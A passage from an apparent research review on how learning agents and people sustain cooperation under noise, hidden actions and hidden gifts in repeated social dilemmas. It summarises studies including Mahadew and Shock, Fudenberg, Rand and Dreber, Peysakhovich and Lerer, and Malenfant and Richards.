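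The comparison agent used the same method but treated the executed actions as the state, so it could not represent a co-player that meant to cooperate but defected by accident. Mahadew and Shock tested both agents at six noise levels, from 0 to 0.25, with 30 random seeds and 5,000 steps per run. Each agent played against a copy of itself, against tit-for-tat, and against win-stay lose-shift.

Against tit-for-tat, the intention-inferring agent did better than the comparison agent until the two converged at ε = 0.25, and its cooperation never collapsed. At ε = 0.1, it found over roughly the first 25 rounds that cooperating was the best way to learn about tit-for-tat's replies. It then settled into mostly cooperating, and both players cooperated in 70% of rounds. The advantage in reward may be small, since in shorter tuning runs at this noise level both agents earned 2.57 per round with their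 selected settings. The comparison is also uneven, as Mahadew and Shock acknowledge, because only the intention-inferring agent knew the true noise level.

When Mahadew and Shock removed the value placed on information, mutual cooperation with tit-for-tat never exceeded 20% for either agent. The intention-inferring agent could still distinguish accidents from deliberate defections, but it no longer explored enough to discover that cooperation would be returned. An agent that looked only one step ahead almost never cooperated with tit-for-tat, even without noise. In both cases the agent could condition on its co-player's behaviour but did not learn to reciprocate.

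At every noise level above zero, both agents learned to exploit win-stay lose-shift by defecting, so cooperation disappeared but rewards stayed high. Without noise, constant defection and mutual cooperation each earn 3 per round against this strategy. With 10% noise, constant defection earns 2.85, while playing win-stay lose-shift in return earns 2.60. The intention-inferring agent took slightly longer to start exploiting the strategy and so earned a little less than the comparison agent.

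### Why two inferring agents can fail together

When two intention-inferring agents played each other, both cooperated in 80% of rounds at ε = 0.05, 60% at 0.10 and 25% at 0.15. These figures count executed acts, so even if both agents always intended to cooperate, both would actually cooperate in only (1 − ε)² of rounds.

The table compares these results with that ceiling and with the long-run rates calculated for pairs of simple fixed strategies under the same kind of noise. Mahadew and Shock did not test those pairs. The last column shows inferring agents that started out expecting their co-player to reciprocate, rather than with no expectation.

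| ε | Ceiling | Tit-for-tat | Generous tit-for-tat, g = 1/3 | Win-stay lose-shift | Inferring agents | Inferring agents expecting reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

At the two lower noise levels, the inferring agents did about as well as generous tit-for-tat, even though they had to learn how their co-player behaved. At ε = 0.15, they did no better than tit-for-tat and worse than the comparison agent, whose performance had declined gradually.

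The cause was a feedback loop between the agents' beliefs. If chance turns several of A's intended cooperative acts into defections within a few rounds, B concludes that A has become hostile, so it defects deliberately. A correctly infers that this defection was deliberate and retaliates. Both agents now have more deliberate defections in their counts, so each has a lower prior that the other meant to cooperate when it judges the next accident. Cooperation with tit-for-tat never collapsed because tit-for-tat has no beliefs for such a loop to change.

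The agents' learned priors fit this account. After 500 rounds, the agents estimated the probability that the co-player would intend to cooperate after mutual cooperation at 0.954, 0.907 and 0.761 for the three noise levels in the table. The attribution rule requires 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 respectively, so the first two estimates barely pass and the third fails.

Mahadew and Shock also calculated how many defections an agent could attribute to noise over its five-round planning horizon, and found that it was two at all three noise levels. A consistently cooperative co-player would stay within that limit at least 97% of the time, and a consistently hostile one less than 3% of the time, so the agents could still tell the two apart when cooperation collapsed. However, the probability that the co-player would keep intending to cooperate for five rounds fell from 0.79 to 0.61 and then 0.26. These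 numbers are very close to the observed cooperation rates, though Mahadew and Shock caution that three data points can't establish the relationship. The estimates also come from the same runs as the cooperation rates, so a low value may be partly a result of the collapse.

The noise level at which cooperation breaks down depends on how often agents revise their model of the co-player and on what they believe at the start. In the tuning runs at ε = 0.05, agents that revised their model every 50 rounds both cooperated in 82% of rounds. Agents that revised it every five rounds both cooperated in only 16%, because they overreacted to short runs of bad luck. Initial beliefs mattered even more. At ε = 0.15, agents that expected reciprocity both cooperated in 71% of rounds, close to the maximum of 72%, but agents with neutral initial beliefs did not reach that level.

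Inferring intentions also matters less when a player has nothing to gain by exploiting a cooperator. Mahadew and Shock found that its advantage largely disappeared in the stag hunt, where mutual cooperation gives each player a higher payoff than defecting against a cooperator.

### How people respond to noise

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), tested how people handle execution errors. They recruited 384 people to play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. A computer reversed each intended move with a known probability. Players learned when their own move had been reversed, but not when their partner's had.

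Fudenberg and colleagues distinguish leniency (continuing to cooperate after a partner's first defection) from forgiveness (returning to cooperation after punishing). The table gives their results for the last four games of each session in the treatments where cooperating gave the partner four times what it cost the cooperator.

| Error rate | Cooperation | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
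| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, a small amount of noise made people much more lenient and did not reduce cooperation. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an error. Cooperation fell at the higher error rate, and it also depended on the benefit of cooperating. With an error rate of 1/8, people cooperated in only 32% of rounds when the benefit was 1.5 times the cost, where permanent defection is the only equilibrium. They cooperated in 49% of rounds when the benefit was 2 times the cost, and 61% when it was 2.5 times. Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016, according to FORRT's atlas of replications.

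Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which strategies their subjects used and found that most lenient players waited for two or three defections before punishing, rather than forgiving at random, as generous tit-for-tat does. Only a third of the strategies in the noisy games relied on the last round alone, compared with about three quarters in games without noise. One weakness of waiting is that a strategy which punishes only after two consecutive defections loses to a partner that alternates between defection and cooperation.

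Fudenberg and colleagues found that nobody used win-stay lose-shift, even when the payoffs made it an equilibrium. Learning algorithms may behave differently from people. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) describes an experiment by Kasberger and colleagues in which Q-learners sustained cooperation partly through win-stay lose-shift.

Perception errors should be harder to deal with, because a player may not know what its partner saw. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) tested this with 206 people under perfect, public and private monitoring. In the public and private treatments, each signal of a player's move was wrong 10% of the time. Expected payoffs were the same in all three treatments, and each round had a 90% chance of being followed by another.

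In the last four games, people cooperated in 46% of rounds under perfect monitoring, 58% under public monitoring and 46% under private monitoring. First-round rates were 65%, 73% and 61%, respectively. Private noise therefore did not reduce overall cooperation below the level under perfect monitoring, even though cooperation is theoretically difficult to sustain under private monitoring.

Leniency again seems to have helped. People who had cooperated and then saw an apparent defection cooperated again 41% of the time under perfect monitoring, 55% under public monitoring and 47% under private monitoring. Aoyagi and colleagues also conclude in the final version, published in 2019, that changes in strategy reduced the harm from noise.

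This behaviour differs from the simplest belief-free equilibrium, in which players must respond more strongly to a noisy signal than to a clear one. With these payoffs, the gap between their cooperation rates after good and bad signals should rise from 0.29 under perfect monitoring to 0.37 in the noisy treatments. Aoyagi and colleagues found that the gap instead fell from 0.35 to 0.25 under public monitoring and 0.30 under private monitoring. Under private monitoring, about 20% of players used one of the most common strategies, which was to keep a running tally of good and bad signals and cooperate as long as the tally was not negative.

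Other experiments suggest that people cannot always offset noise by being lenient. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2008), in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, found that payoffs fell as a public signal became less reliable. *Private Monitoring Revisited* found that people cooperated more when signals were public than when they were private, but only if the benefit of cooperation was low relative to its cost.

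Better information doesn't necessarily lead to more cooperation either. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024) gave some subjects correlated signals, which in theory can help sustain cooperation. Many adjusted their strategies to use the correlation, but they cooperated no more than subjects with independent signals, who were more lenient. Communication was more effective in experiments by Dvorak and Fehrler, where it increased efficiency under every kind of monitoring by helping people coordinate and making them more lenient and forgiving. When actions were noisy, though, cooperation remained stable only if people could talk before every round.

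## Can an agent detect unseen defection from its own rewards?

In a two-player social dilemma, defection always reduces the co-player's reward, so an agent that can't see the other's actions may still notice that it is earning less than it should. Peysakhovich and Lerer used this idea in consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC), a strategy from 2017 that they presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2018. A CCC agent compares its running total of rewards with what it could expect to have earned alongside a cooperative co-player. It cooperates while the total is high enough and defects otherwise.

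Each player sees only its own rewards, so this is a case of private monitoring, where game theorists need elaborate constructions to find a cooperative equilibrium. Peysakhovich and Lerer instead wanted an agent that a designer could enter in a game against unknown opponents. It should cooperate with cooperators, avoid exploitation by defectors, and give everyone else a reason to cooperate. They did not require two such agents to be in equilibrium with each other.

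### Two policies and a switch

Cooperating is a single move in the prisoner's dilemma, but in a video game it is a way of playing over hundreds of steps, which an agent has to learn before it can offer or withhold cooperation. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore trained two policies for each game through self-play, in which two learning agents play each other. In the selfish scheme, each agent received only its own reward, like any independent learner. In the prosocial scheme, each received the sum of both players' rewards, so neither could benefit from an act that lowered the other's reward by more than it raised its own. Selfish training produced defectors, while prosocial training produced cooperators that a defector could easily exploit.

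At each step, a CCC agent follows one of these two policies. Both are memoryless, so the past affects only which one the agent chooses, through the running total.

### A guarantee for the long run

The theory behind CCC uses average reward per step. Let ρ_CC be the agent's long-run average when both players follow the cooperative policy, ρ_CD its average when it cooperates and the co-player defects, and ρ_DD its average when both defect. The agent cooperates if its average so far is above the threshold

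T = (1 − α)ρ_CC + αρ_CD,

and otherwise plays the selfish policy. The slack α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient the agent is. At α = 0 it would demand everything that two cooperators earn, and at α = 1 it would put up with full exploitation.

Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that if the co-player always follows the cooperative policy, both players' average rewards approach what two cooperators earn. They also proved that if the co-player's behavior leaves the agent below T in the long run, the co-player averages no more than it would from mutual defection, which is less than it would have earned by cooperating.

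The second guarantee is easier to prove. An agent whose average stays below T plays the selfish policy from some point on. That policy is part of an equilibrium, so the co-player can do no better than defect in return.

The proof of the first guarantee has two steps. Against a cooperator, the agent averages at least ρ_CC whichever policy it uses, because Peysakhovich and Lerer assume that adding some selfish play never lowers the selfish player's own reward. Since T is below ρ_CC, the agent's total eventually exceeds the threshold by any given margin. Once the margin is large enough to absorb a run of low rewards, the total will very probably stay above the threshold. The agent then cooperates for good, and its earlier defection does not affect the long-run average.

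The assumption about adding selfish play fails in some games. For example, if cooperating means walking to the left side of a room and defecting means walking to the right, an agent that keeps switching between them stays in the middle and earns nothing. For these games, Peysakhovich and Lerer use two thresholds, a lower one for starting to defect and a higher one for returning to cooperation, so that the agent keeps each policy for longer.

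The theorem also requires the game to be ergodic in its rewards, meaning that for any pair of policies, the long-run average reward must be the same whatever state the game starts from. This excludes games in which an early event permanently changes the rewards. For example, if the fish in a lake died out, an agent's average reward would fall towards zero, and even a perfectly cooperative co-player would look like a defector.

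An unknown but permanent condition causes a similar problem. For example, an agent fishing in a poor lake might blame its co-player for a poor catch. Peysakhovich and Lerer suggest that if the condition affects both players equally, the agent could compare the two players' rewards instead. It would then need to know its co-player's rewards, which CCC does not otherwise require during play.

### What the guarantee leaves out

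Mild exploitation can go unpunished. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators average 2 and a cooperator facing a defector averages −1, so α = 0.1 gives a threshold of 1.7. A co-player that defects slightly less than once every ten rounds keeps the agent's average just above 1.7. The agent never responds, and the co-player averages almost 2.1 instead of 2. A smaller α would reduce what the co-player can take, but it would also leave less allowance for bad luck.

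The agent also responds slowly to changes, because its average covers the whole game. A co-player that cooperates for 1,000 rounds of this donation game can then defect for the next 111 without any response. The first version of Capitaine and colleagues' statistical test had the same weakness.

The agent is just as slow to forgive. Suppose the co-player defects for the first 100 rounds and then reforms. The CCC agent cooperated once and has defected ever since, so its total is −1, against a threshold of 170. Each round in which the co-player cooperates and the agent defects adds 3 to the total and 1.7 to the threshold. The co-player must therefore cooperate for about 130 rounds, losing 1 each time, before the agent cooperates again. Peysakhovich and Lerer call such repayment "giving flowers to apologize", and note that a co-player can speed it up by giving the agent extra reward.

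### Setting the threshold from simulated games

Long-run averages are a poor standard early in a game. Rewards vary by chance, the starting position may help or hurt the agent, and a co-player trained separately to cooperate may play slightly differently from the agent's own cooperative policy. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore replaced the fixed threshold with one that changes at every step.

While the real game is running, the agent simulates two batches of 32 games. In one batch, two cooperators play each other. In the other, a cooperator plays a defector. After each real step the agent advances every simulated game by one step and sets the threshold for its total reward at

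(1 − α) × (the q-th quantile of the cooperators' totals) + α × (the mean total of the cooperators facing defectors).

With q = 0.1, for example, the first term uses the total that all but the unluckiest tenth of cooperative pairs reach. Lowering q or raising α lowers the threshold, so the agent mistakes fewer cooperators for defectors but misses more defectors.

The table illustrates this with an invented game. An agent that cooperates earns an average of 1 per step with a cooperative co-player and 0.6 with a defector. In both cases its reward varies independently from step to step, with a standard deviation of 1. After 100 steps its total averages 100 or 60, with a standard deviation of 10. The tenth percentile of the total with a cooperative co-player is 87.2, so with α = 0.05 the threshold is 0.95 × 87.2 + 0.05 × 60 = 85.8. The last two columns give the chance of each mistake at that step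 if the agent has cooperated until then.

| Step | q | α | Threshold | False alarm | Missed defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 18.4 | 9% | 25% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 85.8 | 8% | 0.5% |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 367.7 | 5% | almost 0 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 98.0 | 42% | almost 0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 75.9 | 0.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 73.6 | 0.4% | 9% |

At step 25, the agent would miss one defector in four. By step 400 it would miss almost none, because the gap between the two averages grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the random variation grows only with its square root. For the same reason, if a defector reduced the agent's reward by 0.1 per step instead of 0.4, the agent would need about sixteen times as many steps to tell it from a cooperator as reliably.

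As the game goes on, the allowance for bad luck set by q becomes negligible relative to the total, while the allowance set by α grows in proportion to it. In a very long game, the threshold per step therefore approaches the T of the theorem.

### Fishery

Peysakhovich and Lerer designed a game called Fishery in which neither agent can see what the other does. Two agents live on opposite sides of a lake. Each moves around its own half, a 5-by-5 grid, and sees nothing beyond it. Fish appear at random on either side. They start young, swim towards the other side, and mature if they reach the middle of the lake. An agent catches a fish by moving onto it. A young fish is worth 1 and a mature fish 3.

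An agent that leaves a young fish alone therefore forgoes 1 and gives its co-player a chance to earn 3, the same cost and benefit as in the donation game. If one fish appears on each side and the agents catch every fish they try for, two cooperators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 1 each. If only one defects, it earns 4 and the other earns nothing.

On this arithmetic, a co-player that takes every young fish cuts off all of the cooperator's reward. The cooperator can't see the defection when it happens, but a conspicuous shortage of mature fish follows soon after. In this respect, Fishery is an easy test for CCC. A co-player that took only an occasional young fish would be much harder to detect, and with α = 0.05 the long-run threshold would allow the loss of about one in twenty.

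Peysakhovich and Lerer trained 50 pairs of agents under the two reward schemes, using policy-gradient learning over 40,000 games. The selfish agents tried to eat every fish, while the prosocial agents left the young ones for their co-players. For this game, the researchers avoided methods that rely on learned values, because an agent may see the same thing whether it has just eaten a young fish or let it swim away.

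They then built CCC agents from these policies. In simulated games with q = 0.1 and α = 0.05, cooperators' totals mostly stayed above the threshold when they played each other, but mostly fell below it after a short time when they faced defectors. In 22 matches against unconditional cooperators and defectors, the CCC agents kept cooperating with the cooperators and soon stopped the defectors from fully exploiting them.

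A tournament of 1,000-step games followed, in which agents met opponents they had never trained with. Peysakhovich and Lerer scored each strategy on three measures:

- Self-play is what the strategy earns against a copy of itself.
- Safety is what it earns against a defector, minus what a defector earns against a defector. A large negative number means that defectors can exploit it.
- Incentive is what a co-player earns by always cooperating with it, minus what the co-player earns by always defecting. A positive number means that cooperation pays better.

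Two CCC agents earned high rewards together, a defector could not easily exploit a CCC agent, and a co-player earned more by cooperating with a CCC agent than by defecting against it. In this game, an agent could support cooperation without observing the act it was responding to.

### Judging the act by its expected consequences

Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested CCC in games where everything is visible. These tests show how much an agent loses by ignoring its co-player's actions. The main game was the Pong Players' Dilemma, a version of Atari Pong in which a player that scores a point gets a reward of 1 and its opponent loses 2. Each point lowers the pair's combined reward by 1, so they do best together if nobody scores. Selfish agents learned to try to win every point, while prosocial agents learned to hit the ball gently back and forth.

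The comparison strategy was approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which the same two researchers had developed earlier. It uses the same two trained policies but decides differently when to switch:

1. The agent watches each action of its co-player and compares it with what the cooperative policy would have done.
2. If they differ, the agent estimates how much the co-player stands to gain from the deviation. It can use a learned estimate of future rewards or simulate how the game might continue.
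3. It adds this gain to a running debt.
4. When the debt crosses a threshold, the agent plays the selfish policy for long enough to cancel what the co-player gained, and then returns to cooperation.

This agent can respond to a hostile shot before the ball gets past it, whereas a CCC agent can respond only after losing points. Peysakhovich and Lerer call the first approach intention-based and the second consequentialist.

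They took 18 pairs of trained agents from their earlier work and obtained these results, in reward per game:

| Strategy in the Pong Players' Dilemma | Self-play | Safety | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
| Always defect | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 |
| CCC | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |

Defectors earn −5.9 against each other. Adding this to the safety scores gives the actual losses against a defector, which were 24.3 per game for an unconditional cooperator and 10.5 for a CCC agent. A co-player gained 12.3 by defecting against an unconditional cooperator but lost 3.3 by defecting against CCC.

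CCC therefore did at least as well as the more complicated strategy, which needs either an accurate model of future rewards or many simulations to judge individual actions. Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested CCC in Coins, another fully visible game, and found it as effective as strategies that judged the co-player's actions. In Coins, two agents collect coins of two colours on a grid. An agent gains 1 point for each coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points.

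### When losses are rare and large

A small change to Pong reversed the result. In the risky version, a player that concedes a point loses 20 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The average loss is still 2, so a hostile shot is as harmful in expectation as before. An agent that judges shots by their expected consequences should respond as it did before, but one that responds only after a loss may take a long time to do so. After ten hostile points, the chance that no loss has occurred is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

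Peysakhovich and Lerer ran these games for 1,000 steps, with the following results.

| Strategy in the risky version | Self-play | Safety | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Always defect | −5.8 | 0 | −22.6 |
| CCC | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

CCC still cooperated with itself, but it no longer protected itself well or gave its co-player a reason to cooperate. A co-player now earned 5.7 more by always defecting against CCC than by always cooperating. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat kept almost the same incentive score as before.

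A rough calculation suggests that waiting for the first loss explains most of the damage. The scores imply that a defector wins about 12 points per game against an unconditional cooperator. Suppose a CCC agent cooperates until it first loses 20, and the two play like a pair of defectors from then on. The first loss comes after 7.2 points on average, counting a game with no loss as 12. The CCC agent would then lose about 17 per game and the defector would gain about 5, compared with a loss of 18 and a gain of between 5 and 6 implied by the table.

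In a much longer game, the same CCC agent would spend only a small part of its time waiting, and the theorem's guarantee would take effect. Peysakhovich and Lerer write that detection time depends on how random the rewards are and how long the starting state keeps affecting the game. If either is large, CCC needs long games. The risky version is ergodic, so it satisfies the theorem's central assumption, but 1,000 steps were too few.

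Approximate Markov tit-for-tat's self-play score fell from −1.6 to −3.6, while its safety score improved from −5.2 to −3.1. Rare, large losses make the method's simulations noisier, and Peysakhovich and Lerer note that it now needs large batches of them. Errors in the resulting estimates may have made the agent quicker to punish, which would have helped it against defectors and hurt it against copies of itself.

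An agent that judges its co-player's actions must be able to observe them, and more simulation does not remove this requirement. In Fishery, the co-player acts on the other side of the lake, out of view. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe strategies that rely on observing actions as complex or impossible to implement in partially observed games, and they expect that agents will have to combine evidence from actions and rewards.

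### Bad luck and blame

Luck can hide a defection, as in the risky game, but it can also make a cooperator look guilty. Peysakhovich and Lerer illustrate this with the random dictator game, which Cushman and colleagues introduced in 2009. One player, the dictator, chooses which of two dice to roll, and the roll decides how some money is divided with a partner. The fair die usually gives an equal split and the unfair die usually doesn't. If the dictator picks the fair die and an unequal split comes up anyway, a consequentialist partner treats the dictator as a defector, while an intention-based partner looks at which die the dictator chose.

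People in that experiment relied heavily on the outcome of the roll, more than a partner should when trying to judge the dictator's choice. Peysakhovich and Lerer take this as a sign that people use social rules of thumb that work across many situations, even if those rules are not the best response to each one.

In approximate Markov tit-for-tat, "intention" means only what an act was likely to lead to. The agent would therefore add a clumsy shot to the co-player's debt even if the co-player had meant to hit the ball gently. The agents that Mahadew and Shock built instead tried to infer what the co-player had meant to do.

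The harm from a CCC agent's false alarm depends on the co-player. Against an unconditional cooperator, the mistake corrects itself, since defecting raises the agent's reward until its total is back above the threshold. Against another CCC agent, the same defection lowers the co-player's total and may push it below its own threshold. If both are below, both play the selfish policy. In the donation game, they would then earn 0 per round and never return to an average of 1.7, because neither can earn more unless the other cooperates.

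The theorem does not rule out such feuds, because its first guarantee applies only to a co-player that always cooperates. Two CCC agents kept scores close to zero in both versions of Pong, so feuds were rare or short there. But cooperative Pong produces hardly any points, so it causes few false alarms. A game in which cooperators often suffer losses by chance would be a harder test.

### Who supplied the reciprocity?

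Peysakhovich and Lerer built CCC agents to condition on their co-player's behaviour; the agents did not learn to do this. They chose the prosocial reward that produced the cooperative policy, which required access to both players' rewards during training. They also wrote the switching rule and gave the agent a simulator to run alongside the real game. The simulated defectors were trained selfishly, so the threshold depends on an assumption about what defection will look like.

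In Fishery, co-players' behaviour affected the selfish agents' rewards just as it affected the CCC agents' rewards, but the selfish agents still ate every fish. They had no memory, so they could not have kept a running total even if doing so would have increased their rewards. Fishery therefore shows that the rewards contained enough information for reciprocity and that an agent could use it by storing a single number. The experiments did not test whether a selfish learner with memory would discover such a rule.

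The tournaments also used fixed opponents. Peysakhovich and Lerer argue that if a co-player keeps learning and eventually finds its best long-run reply, a CCC agent can secure at least the reward of mutual defection. They offer no such assurance against an opponent willing to harm itself to destroy value. Even a purely selfish learner might struggle to find the cooperative reply. In the donation game above, a co-player that had defected for 100 rounds would have to cooperate for about 130 more before anything changed, and a learner that experiments with one act at a time would find only that cooperating lowers its reward.

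## What happens when the cooperative act is the one that is hidden?

A CCC agent can notice unseen defection because its own rewards fall short. Unseen help is harder to notice. Someone who finds a free parking space outside their house usually can't tell whether a neighbour left it for them. Malenfant and Richards call such acts hidden gifts in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025), and designed a small game to test whether agents can learn to give them. They published a revised version of the paper in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2026.

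They named the game the Manitokan task after a practice of the Plains Indigenous nations of North America. People left goods at effigies for others to use, and those who took them might never know who had left them. In *Mācistan*, a talk from December 2024, Malenfant mentions food, tools and medicine for travellers.

### One key and two doors

Two agents move around a four-by-four grid that contains one key and two locked doors. The game puts everything in random positions at the start of each episode. Each agent has its own door and earns 0.5 for opening it, which requires the key. If both doors are open, each agent earns a further 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise it ends after 150 steps.

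Because there is only one key, whoever uses it first has to drop it for the other. If that happens in time, both agents can earn 1.5. If the first agent keeps the key, it earns 0.5 and the other earns nothing.

An agent can move forward, turn left or right, pick up the key, drop it, or open a door. It sees only the 3×3 block of squares around it. A key that the other agent has dropped looks the same as one that nobody has touched, so an agent that finds the key can't tell by looking at it whether it is a gift. On such a small grid, though, an agent might sometimes be close enough to see the key appear beside the other agent.

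An agent that opens its door and receives a reward of 1.5 instead of 0.5 could work out that the other agent had already used the only key and left it behind as a gift. But by then the episode is over, so the agent can't do anything in return.

The giver has a different problem, credit assignment, which means working out which earlier action led to a reward. Its extra reward of 1 arrives many steps after it drops the key, and only if the other agent finds the key and takes it to the right door.

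### Nine methods that did worse than chance

Malenfant and Richards tested nine learning methods:

- Plain policy gradient adjusts each agent's policy with the help of a critic, a second network that estimates future reward.
- IPPO and MAPPO use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move a policy. MAPPO also gives the agents a central critic.
- COMA uses a central critic to compare each action with the agent's alternatives.
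- VDN, QMIX and QTRAN combine the agents' Q-values into one value for the team, and MAVEN adds a more thorough method of exploration.
- SAF trains agents with several policies and a channel for sharing information.

All the methods used recurrent policies, so the agents had some memory of the episode. Malenfant and Richards trained each method with ten random seeds, and each seed ran 32 copies of the game in parallel for 10,000 episodes per copy.

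With every method, the agents ended up opening both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Agents trained with VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN sometimes dropped the key early in training, but they later stopped doing so and either kept it or avoided it. MAPPO and SAF agents learned to open their own doors and then almost always kept the key. With IPPO, one agent dropped the key more often as the other dropped it less often, and then the pattern reversed.

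Random agents have an advantage here because they keep dropping the key. Early in training, a learning agent has reason to stop. Suppose its partner is still inexperienced and would get a dropped key to its door only one time in twenty. Dropping the key at the right moment is then worth 0.05 on average, but if the holder drops it too soon, it can lose the 0.5 it was about to earn. An agent that can't distinguish these situations will learn to keep the key. Its partner may later become good at opening doors, which would make a dropped key worth nearly 1, but an agent that never drops the key won't discover this.

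Some of the failures may have little to do with gifts. Malenfant and Richards also trained single agents to fetch a key and open one door. Plain policy gradient and PPO succeeded, but a deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network) never got above 50% success. VDN, QMIX and QTRAN also rely on Q-values, and in the two-agent game they often failed to open even one door. Malenfant and Richards suspect a different cause, that the shared value updates obscured the reward signal with noise from agents that had earned nothing.

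### Adding information about the door and the key

The agents may have confused dropping the key too soon with dropping it at the right time, since their observations didn't explicitly include whether they had opened their door or were holding the key. Malenfant and Richards therefore added both facts to the input and tested plain policy gradient, MAPPO, QMIX and COMA again, but all four still did worse than random agents.

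With this information, an agent could follow a simple rule of taking the key to its door if the door is locked, dropping the key once the door is open, and then leaving the key alone. The rule doesn't require the agent to remember its earlier actions or know what its partner is doing. The agents therefore had the information they needed to give the key away, but they didn't learn to do so.

### Adding the agent's own last action

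The next change was to give each agent its most recent action as an input. A policy network outputs only probabilities, and the program then draws an action from them. The network has no information about which action was drawn unless the program feeds it back or the next observation reveals it. Even a recurrent network that stores every past observation can therefore lack information about which actions it took.

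With this addition, plain policy-gradient agents opened both doors much more often than random agents, but MAPPO, QMIX and COMA still failed. Malenfant and Richards plot the success rates without listing them, so the last column of the table gives the highest number marked on each plot's scale as a rough guide to the rates.

| Input to the agents | Plain policy gradient | Other methods | Top of the scale |
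|---|---|---|---|
| View only | Below random | All eight below random | 0.06 |
| Information on door and key added | Some success, but below random | MAPPO, QMIX and COMA near zero | 0.05 |
| Last action added | Well above random | MAPPO, QMIX and COMA near zero | 0.50 |

Malenfant and Richards attribute the improvement to credit assignment. An agent that knows it dropped the key can connect that act to the collective reward when it arrives. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether the improvement came from information about drops or from information about moves and turns, which could help an agent with such a narrow view find its way around.

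Their follow-up experiments only partly support a simple explanation based on memory. One past action was enough, and eight or sixteen worked about as well, but two or four made performance worse. Shuffling the order of eight past actions reduced success almost to zero, so the agents relied on the order of the actions as well as their content.

It is also unclear why the other methods didn't benefit. Malenfant and Richards suspect that the PPO methods were held back by PPO's limit on each update. At the setting they used, PPO gives no further credit for raising an action's probability once it has risen by 20% in an update. If an agent drops the key 1% of the time, a lucky success would therefore raise that to only about 1.2%, which could make it hard for the agent to learn from rare successes. COMA agents sometimes dropped the key, but their training became unstable, which Malenfant and Richards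 trace to the baseline that COMA uses to compare actions. The methods also differed in their network designs and learning rates, so the experiments don't isolate the cause.

Even the successful agents depended on a fixed turn order. In the main experiments, the same agent always moved first within each step. When Malenfant and Richards alternated the order between episodes, success fell sharply, and when they chose it at random, success almost disappeared. They suggest that the agents could no longer predict who would reach the key first when both were close to it.

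### Correcting for a partner that is still learning

Plain policy-gradient agents that received their last action as input could solve the task, but their success rate varied widely during training. Malenfant and Richards attribute this to the collective reward. Once an agent has opened its door, the value of dropping the key depends on what its partner does next, and the partner's policy keeps changing. An ordinary policy-gradient update doesn't account for this.

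They therefore added a correction term, inspired by LOLA, that estimates how the collective reward changes as the partner learns. The term measures how changing one agent's policy would alter the direction in which the other should adjust its own to earn the collective reward. It weights this effect more heavily when the partner is more certain about its final action.

The derivation assumes that the partner also learns by policy gradient and that the reward can be split into an individual part and a collective part. It applies only to episodes in which both doors were opened. It is also loose in places, such as where it equates the average log-probability of an action with entropy, a measure of randomness, although the two have opposite signs. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the derivation is.

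This version of the correction needs access to the partner's policy. Malenfant and Richards argue that an agent could use its own policy instead, because both agents have the same best policy, and they call this self-correction. In practice, the program calculates a separate policy gradient for the collective reward, divides it by the log-probability of the agent's final action, and adds the result to the usual update.

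These agents trained for 26,000 episodes, with the last action included in their input. All the policy-gradient agents, including the uncorrected ones, reached fairly high success rates on a plot whose axis is marked up to 0.6. They differed mainly in reliability. The uncorrected agents' results had large spikes in variance, the correction made results steadier, and self-correction made them the steadiest. A standard alternative, which rewards agents for keeping their policies random, helped only at the start.

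Two versions of LOLA succeeded about as often as self-correction but were less stable, even though LOLA uses the partner's actual policy. When only one of the two agents used self-correction, results were still steadier than usual, but the agents succeeded later and less often than when both used it. Reversing the sign of the self-correction term made agents compete for the key and stop dropping it, so the term affects both what agents learn and how steadily they learn it.

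Malenfant and Richards also report a correlation of 0.996 between the size of the self-correction term and the success rate. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the term is calculated from the collective reward and is zero when there is none. They did not report a test that increased the collective reward without adding a correction, which would have been more useful because self-correction also changes how much agents learn from successful episodes.

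### Nobody gains by keeping the key

The Manitokan task is fully cooperative. After an agent has opened its door, keeping the key earns it nothing and dropping the key can only help it, so an agent that keeps the key is making a mistake, not defecting. The experiments show how hard it can be to learn to help when the help is hidden, but not that hidden help causes defection in a social dilemma.

They don't test reciprocity either, because the giver's reward comes from the game and the partner cannot repay the giver before the episode ends.

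When Malenfant and Richards removed the collective reward, the agent that reached the key first kept it, and the agents never opened both doors. Removing only the individual reward greatly reduced success, perhaps because agents no longer received an early reward for learning to use the key. A bonus for dropping the key after opening the door made agents learn faster, but a penalty for holding it after opening the door made them avoid the key.

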